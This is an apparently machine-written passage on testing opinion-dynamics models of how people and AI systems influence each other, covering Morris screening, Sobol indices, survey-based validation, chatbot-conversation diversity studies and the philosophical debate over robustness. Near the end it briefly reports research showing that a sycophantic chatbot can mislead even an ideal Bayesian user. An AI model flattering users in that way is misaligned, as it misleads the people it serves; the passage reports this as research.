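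The outcome measured in the test case is the final variance of opinions as a share of the initial variance. Most versions of the test case involve no chance, so one run per combination is enough. In the one version that does involve chance, the AI reports the opinion of one randomly chosen person, and averaging 100 runs reduces the random error in the final consensus from 0.09 to 0.009.

### Why changing one assumption at a time is not enough

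The most common shortcut is to change one assumption at a time while keeping the others at their base-case values. This misses interactions, where the effect of one assumption depends on another.

Suppose the base case is a closed population that follows the repulsion rule, so 125% of the variance remains. Opening the population to 20% turnover lowers this only to 123%. Letting the AI teach newcomers before they arrive has no effect on its own, because a closed population has no newcomers. But when both changes are made, and newcomers give the AI a weight of 0.5 while they form their first opinions, only 10% of the variance remains. A modeller who tested each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

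The problem gets worse as the number of assumptions grows. Saltelli and colleagues picture the combinations of three assumptions as a cube with the base case at its centre. Changing one assumption at a time never reaches the corners, where several assumptions differ from the base case at once. All the combinations tried lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, and that ball fills about half of the cube. With ten assumptions, the equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of the space.

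One-at-a-time analysis is adequate if a model is linear, because changing one assumption then has the same effect whatever values the others take. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that about a third relied on this method, although fewer than a tenth of the models were clearly linear. Researchers still use it for opinion models. For example, *Equilibria and Consensus in Mixed Weighted-Average and Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (2026) tests its simulations by changing the network size, people's inertia and their starting opinions one at a time.

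### Screening many assumptions

The Morris method also changes one assumption at a time, but it does so from many different starting points. If *f* is the model's outcome and *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the assumptions, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the elementary effect of assumption *i* is:

EEᵢ = [*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ + Δ, …, *x*ₖ) − *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ, …, *x*ₖ)] / Δ

The modeller calculates this effect from *r* random starting points, then takes two summaries:

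μ*ᵢ = average of |EEᵢ|

σᵢ = standard deviation of EEᵢ

The first summary measures how much the assumption matters. It uses absolute values because positive and negative effects could otherwise cancel out, as *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) notes. The second measures how much the effect varies with the starting point. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) explains that the two summaries sort assumptions into those with negligible effects, those with large and constant effects, and those whose effects are non-linear or depend on other assumptions.

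For example, suppose a population follows simple averaging, and the weight that newcomers give the AI before they arrive rises from 0 to 0.5. With no turnover, the remaining variance doesn't change, so the elementary effect is 0. With 2% turnover, the remaining variance falls from 5.4% to 1.3%, an effect of −0.08. With 20% turnover, it falls from 41% to 10%, an effect of −0.61. The average size of the effect is 0.23 and its standard deviation is 0.27, so early teaching matters, but how much depends heavily on turnover. A full screening would draw the turnover rates at random and vary the other assumptions too.

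Morris screening needs only *k* + 1 runs for each starting point. According to *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012), a full analysis of variance for a model with 12 inputs needs at least 14,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as the screening. A language-model simulation with 100 agents takes about 40,000 calls per run, as estimated earlier, so the full analysis would take at least 560 million calls and the screening about 5.6 million. Even the screening may take too many calls to be practical, which is another reason to fit an equation to the agents and vary the equation instead.

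### Dividing up the variation

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, give each assumption a share of the variation in the outcome. If *Y* is the outcome and *X*ᵢ is one of the assumptions, the first-order index is:

*S*ᵢ = Var[E(*Y* | *X*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

The index for an assumption *X*ᵢ is the share of the outcome's variance that would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned the true value of *X*ᵢ. To calculate it, the modeller averages the outcome over all the other assumptions for each value of *X*ᵢ, then divides the variance of these averages by the total variance of the outcome.

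The total index also includes interactions:

*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all assumptions except *X*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

The total index of an assumption *X*ᵢ is the share of the variance in the model's output that would remain, on average, if the modeller knew everything except *X*ᵢ. If the total index is zero, the assumption can safely be fixed at any value in its range. A first-order index of zero isn't enough to justify this, because the assumption may still matter in combination with others. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) cites evidence that Morris screening agrees well with the total index.

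The test case has few enough combinations to calculate both indices by hand. The table gives the share of the initial variance that remains under four rules, with the settings from earlier sections and 20% turnover in the open population.

| Rule | Closed | Open | Average | Effect of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 0 | 0.41 | 0.205 | +0.41 |
| Anchored averaging | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.380 | +0.26 |
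| Bounded confidence | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.840 | +0.08 |
| Repulsion | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.240 | −0.02 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.758 | 0.666 | +0.18 |

If all eight combinations count equally, the calculation has four steps:

1. The average squared distance of the eight outcomes from 0.666 is 0.1787. This is the total variance to divide up.
2. The average squared distance of the four rule averages from 0.666 is 0.1635, or 91.5% of the total. This is the first-order index of the rule.
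3. The averages for closed and open populations are each 0.091 from 0.666. The square of this is 0.0083, or 4.7% of the total. This is the first-order index of openness.
4. The remaining 0.0068, or 3.8%, is the interaction. It arises because opening the population has a different effect under each rule.

The total indices are 95.3% for the rule and 8.5% for openness. They add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

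These figures barely depend on how quickly people settle under anchored averaging. The one-round version of that rule leaves 40% of the variance in the open population instead of 51%, and the shares are then 93.3% for the choice of updating rule, 3.3% for openness and 3.4% for the interaction between them.

### The shares depend on what is compared

The rule's share is so large partly because the comparison includes repulsion, which produces the most extreme outcomes. Given the experiments described earlier, automatic repulsion is unlikely, so a modeller might give it less weight or leave it out.

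| Rules compared | Rule | Openness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equal weights | 91.5% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| All four, repulsion weighted 10% and the others 30% each | 86.6% | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| Without repulsion | 78.0% | 17.0% | 5.0% |
| Simple and anchored averaging only | 20.6% | 75.6% | 3.8% |

Without repulsion, the average outcomes for the other three rules are 0.205, 0.380 and 0.840. Their variance is 0.0717, out of a total of 0.0919, so the choice of rule explains 78% of the variation. With only the two averaging rules, openness matters far more than the choice of rule. Each rule behaves the same way in every row, so a statement such as "the updating rule explains 92% of the variation" means little without the list of rules and their weights.

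Adding an assumption can also change the ranking. Suppose all the populations are open with 20% turnover, and the second assumption is whether newcomers give the AI a weight of 0 or 0.5 before they arrive. The four rules leave between 41% and 123% of the variance without this early teaching (a weight of 0), and between 10% and 13% with it (a weight of 0.5). Early teaching accounts for 67% of the variation, the rule for 16% and their interaction for 17%. If the AI shapes people's first opinions this strongly, knowing which of these rules they follow later would hardly improve a prediction of diversity.

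According to Saltelli and colleagues, a modeller can use such results to decide which assumptions to collect more data on, namely those with the largest shares, and can set those that contribute very little to fixed values. In the comparison without repulsion, the updating rule would be the first thing to study. If only the averaging rules were plausible, it would be better to study how quickly people enter and leave.

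### Changing a number and swapping a rule

Unlike numerical parameters such as the confidence bound, updating rules usually have no natural order or intermediate values. No rule lies halfway between bounded confidence and Bayesian updating, so switching between them has no step size Δ by which to divide the change in output to get an elementary effect. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore treat alternative rules as categories and combine each one with a few values of every numerical parameter.

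They applied this to the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation in which problems, solutions, decision makers and opportunities to decide move through an organization and meet by chance. They varied three rules and seven numbers, which gave 11,664 combinations, ran each one 100 times, and measured the share of decisions that solved a problem. The most important assumption was whether a hierarchy restricted which problems people could consider at each opportunity. Because this is a rule, an analysis that varied only the numbers would have missed it.

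Swapping a rule tests the model's structure, but the comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same. In the test case, the AI, the starting opinions and the weight of 0.2 are the same under all four rules, and someone at 0.3 responds to the first report in the same way under each. The differences in final variance therefore don't come from making people more responsive under one rule than another.

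Replacing one updating rule with another sometimes only changes a parameter, since simple averaging is a special case of both anchored averaging and bounded confidence. Chuang and Rogers write many opinion models as a single formula with four components: attraction to a message, reinforcement by it, a preference for similar views, and repulsion. By varying the strength of one component, researchers can find the point at which the outcome changes, which they can't do by swapping whole rules.

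Other swaps change so much that they produce a new model. Borgonovo and colleagues distinguish a model's principles from the assumptions that put them into practice, but concede that the line between the two is not sharp. The four rules in the table all describe a person by an opinion and a fixed way of reacting to the AI's report. Bayesian updating also requires the person to have a level of confidence and a belief about where the report comes from. Comparing it with the four rules is closer to comparing two theories than to a sensitivity analysis, so it is not in the table.

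Each rule also has its own settings, which complicates the indices. For example, the confidence bound exists only under bounded confidence, so it can't vary independently of the rule. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) lists independent inputs and a single-number outcome as conditions for Sobol indices. One solution is to treat each rule and its settings as a group. Another is to analyse each rule separately.

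In a separate analysis of bounded confidence, bounds of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.45 left 100%, 80% and 0% of the variance in a closed population, and 100%, 88% and 41% in an open one. The bound accounts for 89% of the variation among these six results, openness for 5% and their interaction for 6%. The choice of bound can therefore matter about as much as the choice among the four rules, but the main table doesn't show this because it uses only one bound.

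The importance of a parameter can also depend on the rule. *Ideologically Motivated Biases in a Multiple Issues Opinion Model* (2019) calculates Sobol indices for three versions of a model in which people hold opinions on several issues. The parameter for how easily people are influenced had the largest effect on the spread of opinions only in the version where a person's opinion on one issue didn't depend on their opinions on the others.

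### When an effect changes direction

Sobol indices measure the size of an effect but not its direction. In the test case, opening the population raises the variance by 0.18 on average but lowers it slightly under repulsion, so whether turnover preserves diversity depends on the update rule.

Such reversals can be common even when the average effect is clear. On average, more opportunities to decide raised the share of decisions that solved a problem in the Garbage Can Model, but they lowered it in 26.5% of combinations. All the reversals occurred when there was no hierarchy among problems, where more opportunities helped in 47% of cases and hurt in the rest. Borgonovo and colleagues found this by drawing a line between each pair of combinations that differed in only one assumption and colouring it by whether the outcome rose or fell. They also tested whether each change was larger than chance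 would produce, since small random differences can look like reversals.

### How the analysis can mislead

An average over runs may not match the result of any run. Suppose a model with random meetings ends in full agreement in half its runs, and in two equal camps at 0.1 and 0.9 in the other half. The final variance is 0 in the runs that end in agreement and 0.16 in those that end in two camps, so the average is 0.08. This is also the initial variance of the test case, so a modeller who saw only the average might conclude that the loop had changed nothing. Plotting the outcomes of individual runs would reveal the two groups. The modeller could then separately analyse the chance of ending in each group and the variance within it.

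Coarse sampling can miss a threshold. In the closed test case, the remaining variance drops to zero at a bound of 0.4. Someone who tested only 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 would find 100%, 80% and 80% of the variance remaining, and could wrongly conclude that the outcome levels off. Because of rounding errors, it is also safer to avoid bounds of exactly 0.2 or 0.4 unless the program uses exact fractions, as Hegselmann recommends.

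Modellers sometimes reduce the number of runs by fitting a simpler formula, called a surrogate, to a sample of results. *A bounded confidence approach to understanding user participation in peer production systems* (2011) calculates Sobol indices from a surrogate, with the confidence bound drawn evenly from 0 to 0.5. A smooth surrogate can blur a sudden jump, so modellers need to check it against extra runs of the original model near any suspected threshold. Varying one number in small steps helps here, though it can't measure interactions.

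The range chosen for each assumption affects the result as much as the sampling does. If the open population in the main table had 2% turnover instead of 20%, openness would account for less than 0.1% of the variation instead of 4.7%. A modeller could choose the lower figure to defend a closed model or the higher one to criticize it. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs to get a more desirable range of predictions. Setting the ranges before seeing any results, and giving a reason for each, makes this harder. To check that narrow ranges hadn't made the rules look more important than they were, Borgonovo and colleagues repeated their analysis with much wider ranges for six of their numbers, and the findings did not change.

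The outcome also depends on when the modeller measures it. In the closed test case, simple and anchored averaging leave almost the same variance after two rounds, so an early measurement would make the anchor seem irrelevant. *Equilibria and Consensus in Mixed Weighted-Average and Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* counts how many simulated populations get close to agreement within 100,000 updates. This measure doesn't distinguish a population that would agree after 200,000 updates from one that never would. If a prediction concerns the long run, the modeller should extend the runs until the indices stop changing. If it concerns the next ten years, the modeller should measure at ten years, even if opinions are still changing, which requires estimating how long a round lasts.

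## Checking the model against records of real populations

Modellers check whether a model's predictions are true by comparing them with records of real populations, such as repeated opinion surveys or logs of chatbot conversations. Sensitivity analysis can't replace this check, because it shows only how the predictions depend on the model's assumptions.

### Fitting, forecasting and the null model

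Starnini and colleagues define calibration as estimating a model's settings from data, and validation as testing its predictions. A fair validation uses data that the modeller held back during calibration, usually from later years, because a flexible model can fit the data used to calibrate it even if it is wrong.

A forecast should also be compared with a baseline, usually at least the null model, which predicts that nothing will change. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) shows why this comparison is necessary. Three machine-learning methods produced plausible forecasts of a simulated series that moved purely at random, but all had slightly larger errors than the null model.

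Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, turn the comparison into a score:

explained variance = 1 − (model's error) / (null model's error)

A perfect model scores 1, a model that does as well as the null model scores 0, and one that does worse than the null model scores below 0. The error is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual opinion distributions, which is the average distance people's opinions would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other.

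Suppose the people in the test case follow anchored averaging, but a modeller assumes simple averaging. If the modeller calibrates simple averaging on the first two rounds, it gives the AI a weight of 0.2 and scores 0.88. On the next four rounds, which the modeller held back, it scores −1.05 because it predicts continued convergence while real opinions are settling. People give the AI a weight of 0.2 in every round, but a modeller who calibrated simple averaging on rounds 10 to 15 would get a best weight of almost zero, because a population that has nearly settled looks like one in which nobody influences anyone.

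### Four models and the European Social Survey

Moor-Smith and Carpentras tested the Deffuant-Weisbuch and Hegselmann-Krause models, a model derived from experiments, and a model by Duggins that combines several psychological effects, such as conformity and intolerance of distant views. They first checked their method on simulated data. Each model generated 100 datasets of 1,000 people over ten time steps, and they calibrated it on the first five.

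Calibration found settings that predicted about as well as the original ones when opinions changed enough. If opinions changed little, the null model could predict better than even the model that had generated the data, because chance meetings differ between runs. The Duggins model varied so much from run to run that 72% of its reruns did worse than the null model, even with the correct settings.

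In such cases, calibration often made the models "freeze", or predict no change, by reducing the number of meetings, the confidence bound or people's social reach to nearly zero. Adding a little random noise to the simulated opinions did not harm three of the models, but adding more made them freeze too.

The researchers then tested the models against the European Social Survey, which has asked people in many countries the same questions about every two years since 2002. Most answers barely changed, so they chose six topics with relatively large changes: trust in people in Hungary, happiness and religious belief in Portugal, attitudes to immigration in the UK, trust in the United Nations in Slovenia, and satisfaction with democracy in Finland. After calibration, the models mostly predicted almost no change in opinion. On all six topics, their scores clustered around zero, and none consistently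 beat the null model.

### Is the rule wrong, or can't the data show it?

Moor-Smith and Carpentras conclude that real opinions don't follow the dynamics of any of the four models. They argue that a weak signal can't explain why calibration failed on real data, since it worked on simulated data with similar amounts of change. But the simulations followed the same 1,000 people throughout, while the survey had different respondents each time.

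The chosen topics changed by at least 0.3 in total over ten steps, or about 0.03 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. If each survey reached 1,500 people whose views were spread evenly over an eleven-point scale, two surveys taken on the same day would differ by about 0.012 just because different people answered. By a rough calculation, this sampling error would limit even a correct model to a score of about 0.6, but it wouldn't reduce the score to zero.

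A likelier explanation is that the models leave out events. In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, two people who compromise move the same distance in opposite directions, so the population's average never changes. Suppose a recession lowers everyone's satisfaction with democracy by 0.05. The null model's error is then 0.05. The Deffuant-Weisbuch model's error is at least 0.05 whatever its settings, because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never smaller than the difference between their averages. Its best possible score is therefore zero, which it can reach by leaving every opinion unchanged. The noise test doesn't cover this case, because it changed each simulated person's opinion independently instead of moving everyone in the same direction.

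If that is the reason, the frozen fits show only that influence between people, as these models describe it, can't account for the changes in the surveys. People may still influence each other. A model of the human-AI loop might do better where the AI pushes opinions in one direction, but it would have to separate that push from the effects of news and politics.

Surveys that question different people in each round can support forecasts that beat the null model. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They assumed that an opinion spreads faster when widely accepted arguments, such as those about harm or fairness, support it better than they support the opposite view. They measured this advantage by asking people which arguments justify each side.

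In a test on past data, the model predicted the popularity of 63 opinions in 2018 from surveys up to 2010. Its average squared error was 19.9, compared with 44.9 for the null model. A second forecast, registered before the next survey results came out, had an error of 29.7 on 60 opinions, against 32.7 for the null model, and got the direction of change right for 68% of them. This second improvement over the null model is modest, but the period included a pandemic that changed how the survey was conducted.

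The forecast contains no updating rule for individuals, only a steady push on each issue. Its success suggests that the four models failed at least partly because they lacked such a push. But simple benchmarks are generally hard to beat. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) found that social scientists' forecasts were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models.

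### Recovering the confidence bound

Even if people followed bounded confidence, researchers would still have to estimate its settings. Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, tested whether this is possible under very favourable conditions. They simulated a version of the Deffuant-Weisbuch model with a slightly gradual cut-off, and assumed that the statistician knew everyone's first opinion, who met whom, and which meetings led to a compromise.

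The confidence bound is easy to recover from these data. In a simulated group of ten people, its average error was about 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the error shrank with more data. The exact limit that the proof puts on this error is wrong because the final step reverses an inequality, but the simulations confirm that the error is tiny.

The fraction that people move when they compromise is harder to estimate. The standard method overestimated it by 10% to 15%, and more data did not remove the error. Borile and colleagues suggest this happens because only successful meetings provide information about the fraction, and these are more common when people move a lot. When both settings were unknown, quite different pairs of settings fitted almost equally well for some populations.

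Summary data make the problem worse. Suppose a researcher knows only that the variance in the test case fell by 10% in one round. A bound of 0.45 with a weight of 0.05 on the AI would explain this, and so would a bound of 0.25 with a weight of 0.29. In the long run, the variance falls to zero under the first pair of settings but only to 80% of its original value under the second. A researcher with the full distribution could tell the two pairs apart, since the groups at 0.1 and 0.9 move only under the wider bound.

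*Inference of interaction kernels in mean-field models of opinion dynamics* (2022) proves that, in a large bounded-confidence population, certain measurements of the full distribution of opinions are enough, in principle, to determine exactly how influence depends on the distance between people's opinions. The proof assumes that people follow a bounded-confidence rule, so it can't show whether they do.

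Records of who reshares whose posts are easier to obtain than records of every meeting between people. Vendeville (2025), in *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations*, tested the voter model on retweets from the 2017 French presidential election. In this model, people repeatedly copy the opinion of a random contact. With the opinions of party and activist group accounts held fixed, the model's equilibrium matched the party each user supported for 92.5% of users.

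Much of this success comes from the data rather than the copying rule. For the 73% of users who had retweeted a political account directly, choosing the party they retweeted most was right 95.1% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the model. The model's main advantage was that it also covered the other users, and it was right for about 82% of them. But people often retweet what they already agree with, and the test used a single period, so it doesn't show that retweets changed anyone's mind.

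### Following the same people

Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can show whether changes of opinion last. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) compared active updating, in which a change carries over to the next survey, with settled dispositions, in which people's answers vary around a fixed personal baseline. Someone who answers 0.3 and then 0.5 fits both, so researchers need a third answer to see whether such people tend to stay at 0.5 or return to 0.3.

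Vaisey and Kiley analysed 183 questions from three General Social Survey panels, each interviewed three times about two years apart. Across 536 combinations of question and panel, a model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% and a model of active updating in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. This supports anchored averaging over simple averaging, because an anchor pulls people back after a temporary change.

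The anchor may still move over longer periods. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that researchers find stability in short panels but find changes after major life transitions in long ones. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes part of the disagreement to tests of whether people change rather than how much. The General Social Survey panels ended in 2014, so they can't show whether regular chatbot use would move people's baselines.

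### Diversity in chatbot conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop itself in WildChat, a public dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a site offering access to ChatGPT. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, then used language models to extract the concepts in users' messages and pick out the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden.

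The main measure, lineage diversity, uses a tree of all the concepts, with broad topics at the top and specific ones at the bottom. It measures the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. A general effect of chatbots on their users would not obviously produce opposite trends. Qiu and colleagues suggest that specialized tasks may have moved from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains the difference in value-laden concepts.

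They also tested whether diversity fell faster after the site switched to a newer version of a model. They used a regression-kink design, which tests for a change in slope instead of a sudden jump (*Regression Discontinuity Designs*, 2021). For example, there would be a kink if diversity had been falling by 0.01 a month and began to fall by 0.02 a month right after a switch. On the main measure, the slope turned significantly downwards at all three switches. Results for the last GPT-3.5 switch varied with the measure, as did the trend among GPT-3.5 users.

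The last column of the table comes from a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users. This analysis estimated the lasting effect of version switches on each person's diversity, controlling for time, language and other differences. A p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Measure | Trend among GPT-3.5 users | Slope change at last GPT-3.5 switch | Per-user estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-laden | Up | Down | Down, p = 0.07 |
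| Lineage diversity, all conversations | Down | Down | Down, p = 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity, automated use removed | Up | Not significant | Down, p = 0.35 |
| Depth in the tree, value-laden | Down | Not significant | Down, p = 0.98 |
| Entropy across topics, value-laden | Not significant | Not significant | Down, p = 0.035 |
| Difference between conversations, value-laden | Up | Not significant | Down, p = 0.03 |

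All six per-user estimates are negative, but only two are significant. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. However, this correction is strict for measures that overlap so much.

The kinks are also weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. Ando (2013), in *How Much Should We Trust Regression-Kink-Design Estimates?*, shows that the method can produce a false kink when the true relationship is a smooth curve. When the horizontal axis is time, other events near the switch date can also affect the result. Hausman and Rapson (2017), in *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, warn that estimates may also be biased if researchers ignore how each day's data depend on those of earlier days. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they aren't yet certain why diversity dropped.

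A real kink could have causes other than the loop. A new version may answer in a different style or refuse different requests, which would change what users write next even if the company hadn't trained it on new human data. The measures also track topics rather than opinions. Users who argue for and against abortion mention the same concept, so the range of topics could narrow while disagreement stays the same, or the reverse.

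A year of chatbot data also lacks a baseline from before chatbots, so it can't show whether a trend began earlier. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well a classifier could identify scientists' native languages from their English writing. The classifier's score fell by 10 to 12 points over three periods, but most of the fall came before large language models, around the time neural machine translation spread. The later fall was not statistically significant.

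### Data that could separate the rules

Even a clear fall in the diversity of opinions would not show which updating rule people follow. In the test case, simple averaging, anchored averaging and bounded confidence all predict a fall, and so does Bayesian updating by people who know where the AI's report comes from. Researchers could use the size of the fall to distinguish these rules only if they also knew how much weight people give the AI.

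Better data would include the same people's opinions, measured at least three times, and what the AI told them in between. Researchers could then compare how far people's opinions moved with how far the AI's answers were from their views, as they do in controlled experiments, and check whether the changes lasted.

Randomized trials would separate the AI's effect from everything else that changes over time. Qiu and colleagues argue that AI companies are well placed to run such trials, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. A company could also give randomly chosen users a version trained without recent user data, while everyone else gets the usual version. If the two versions were otherwise alike, a difference in how the two groups' opinions changed would be direct evidence that retraining on people's views affects those views.

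## Deciding what a model may be used for

AI companies already have to decide how often to retrain their systems, how far to personalize them and what to tell users about where answers come from. Simple models of how people and AI influence each other could guide these choices, but they rest on assumptions their makers know to be false. The bounded-confidence models that researchers tested against opinion surveys also predicted opinions no better than assuming they would not change. Several of these models sometimes give the same result, but philosophers of science have long argued about how strongly this supports the result.

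### When false models agree

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) gives the classic argument for trusting a result that several models share. Any workable model of a population simplifies, so its result may come from the simplifications. The ecologist Richard Levins therefore proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and if the models led to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem.

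One such theorem was that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. Three quite different models led to it, including one that tracked genes. Levins contrasted this with the fragile result that populations able to grow faster are smaller on average. This second result follows from a standard growth equation, but adding deaths from outside predators can reverse it.

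Harris (2021) recounts in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that the philosopher Michael Weisberg later turned the idea into four steps. The modeller checks whether several models share a result, finds the core assumption they have in common, states that the result follows from this core if nothing else interferes, and then looks for conditions under which it no longer follows.

The usual illustration is the Volterra principle, which concerns a poison that kills predators and prey alike. In the simplest model, with *n* prey and *k* predators:

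d*n*/dt = *gn* − *cnk*

d*k*/dt = *scnk* − *mk*

Here *g* is the growth rate of the prey, *c* the rate at which predators catch them, *s* the number of new predators per catch, and *m* the predators' death rate. The two populations balance at *n* = *m*/(*sc*) and *k* = *g*/*c*. A poison that kills both species at an additional rate *d* changes these to (*m* + *d*)/(*sc*) and (*g* − *d*)/*c*, so there are more prey and fewer predators. Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman found the same effect in simulations of individual animals, which suggests that it doesn't depend on these particular equations.

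### When they agree and are all wrong

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, replied that models can agree because they share a mistake. They warned that perhaps "robustness simply reflects something common among the frameworks and not something about the world" (quoted in Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023, *Robustness analysis*). Anything that all the models imply is true if at least one of them is true, but their agreement proves nothing if they are all false.

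Alexandrova and Odenbaugh (2011), in *Buyer beware*, concluded that robustness checks can help discover hypotheses but cannot confirm them. They argued that modellers never manage to replace all their false assumptions, and that models built with the same toolbox are rarely independent. In one of their examples, a model of how forests change, the result held without the assumption that a new tree instantly replaces each dead one, but other false assumptions remained.

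Harris explains why agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between instruments. If several bathroom scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because that weight would cause all the readings. The world doesn't cause a model's output in this way, so the truth of a result wouldn't by itself explain why several false models produce it.

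The defenders concede much of this. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) wrote that observation is needed both to choose a model's core assumptions and to test what follows from them. In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) also require core assumptions to be at least reasonably realistic. They add that no model ever has all its false assumptions replaced, so requiring this would rule out learning from models.

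Whether agreement between models can count as confirmation in any sense is still disputed. McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that a modeller who derives a result again learns only a logical truth, which should change no probabilities. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, answers that real modellers don't know in advance what their assumptions imply, so a new derivation can reasonably raise their confidence that the core is responsible for the result. Even on this account, empirical support has to come from evidence about the models' parts or results. In practice, agreement supports the statement "if the core holds, the result follows", but showing that the core holds takes a separate argument.

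### What models of the loop have in common

In the closed test case, simple averaging, anchored averaging and bounded confidence all predict that an AI reporting the average opinion reduces the variance of opinions. Their agreement supports the prediction less than agreement among three independent rules would, because simple averaging is a special case of the other two. The prediction fails under repulsion, so it needs the condition that nobody moves away from the AI's report. Researchers therefore need to measure whether people do move away.

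Houkes and colleagues distinguish changing a model's numbers, changing its structure, and changing the whole framework. Acemoglu and colleagues call training weights "robust" if they improve accuracy across many networks and levels of reliance on the AI, but they assume throughout that people update by simple averaging. Their theorem therefore covers changes in the numbers, and its conclusion might not hold under a different updating rule. Replacing equations with language-model agents changes the framework. When Nasim and Fay did this with their two campaigns, the best timing changed.

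Nearly all the models share four further assumptions:

- Each opinion is one number. An AI could bring people together on one question while their disagreement moves to another, and these models would record only the agreement.
- The updating rule never changes. Real users may learn to discount an AI, or come to depend on it.
- There is a single AI. Competing systems with different users might keep different views alive.
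- Nobody thinks of a new argument. People only redistribute the opinions that existed at the start.

The last assumption strongly affects the result in the test case. Suppose that in each round new arguments shift every person's opinion by a random amount, independently of everyone else's, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under simple averaging, the variance then follows *V*(t+1) = 0.64 *V*(t) + 0.01 and settles at 0.028, which is 35% of its starting value, instead of zero. However many closed models predict complete consensus, they could all be wrong because they leave out new arguments.

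Each assumption has exceptions, such as language-model agents that exchange arguments, but there are still too few to show which results would hold without the shared assumptions.

### Possibility, ranking and forecasting

Whether these weaknesses disqualify a model depends on its intended use. The least demanding use is showing that an outcome is possible, which takes only one model with correct mathematics and assumptions that aren't absurd. Chandra and colleagues showed in this way that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even an ideal Bayesian, which refutes the idea that only irrational users are at risk. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* reports a tipping point that its equations don't produce, so it doesn't show that one is possible. A broader claim, such as that lock-in could occur on any kind of platform, would need agreement across models. *Robustness in evolutionary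 explanations* (2017) argues that such agreement is necessary for explaining how a phenomenon could arise when it occurs in many different systems.

To rank two designs, a model must put them in the same order under every plausible rule, but it doesn't have to get the size of either effect right. Levins argued in 1966 that modellers can't maximize generality, realism and precision together. He preferred to give up precision and predict only which of two quantities is larger, which is what a ranking does. The comparison must also use the same population and the same weight on the AI for both designs.

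Forecasting the size or date of an effect is the most demanding use of a model. The modeller has to estimate the settings for a particular population, find out how much real time a round represents, and predict later data better than the null model does. Levins described fishery biologists who worked this way, giving up generality to measure what mattered for one species over a short period.

Moor-Smith and Carpentras argue that a model that often predicts badly should not be used for policy. That standard is right for forecasts but too strict for ranking AI designs. If a recession lowers trust in government by the same amount under two designs, a model that ignores the recession will get both levels of trust wrong but may still get the difference between them right. It can rank the designs wrongly if the recession affects them differently, for example because one AI discusses it more than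 the other. A poor forecasting record is therefore a reason to test a ranking in a randomized trial before acting on it widely.

### Four proposals under different rules

The table compares three designs in the closed test case, where people don't talk to each other. One local AI serves people in the lower half of the opinion scale and another serves those in the upper half, with the group at 0.5 divided equally between them. They report the average opinion of their users, 0.26 and 0.74 respectively. The personalized AI predicts each person's opinion perfectly and reports it back to them. The figures are the share of the initial variance that remains in the long run.

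| Rule | One AI for everyone | Two local AIs | Personalized AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 0% | 72% | 100% |
| Anchored averaging | 25% | 79% | 100% |
| Bounded confidence (bound 0.25) | 80% | 72% | 100% |
| Repulsion (thresholds 0.25 and 0.35) | 125% | 72% | 100% |

Replacing one AI with two local ones raises the final variance under both averaging rules but lowers it under bounded confidence and repulsion. Under averaging, the local AIs keep the two halves of the population from converging. Under repulsion, a single AI's report of 0.5 drives people at 0.1 and 0.9 to the ends of the scale, whereas local reports of 0.26 and 0.74 are close enough to attract them.

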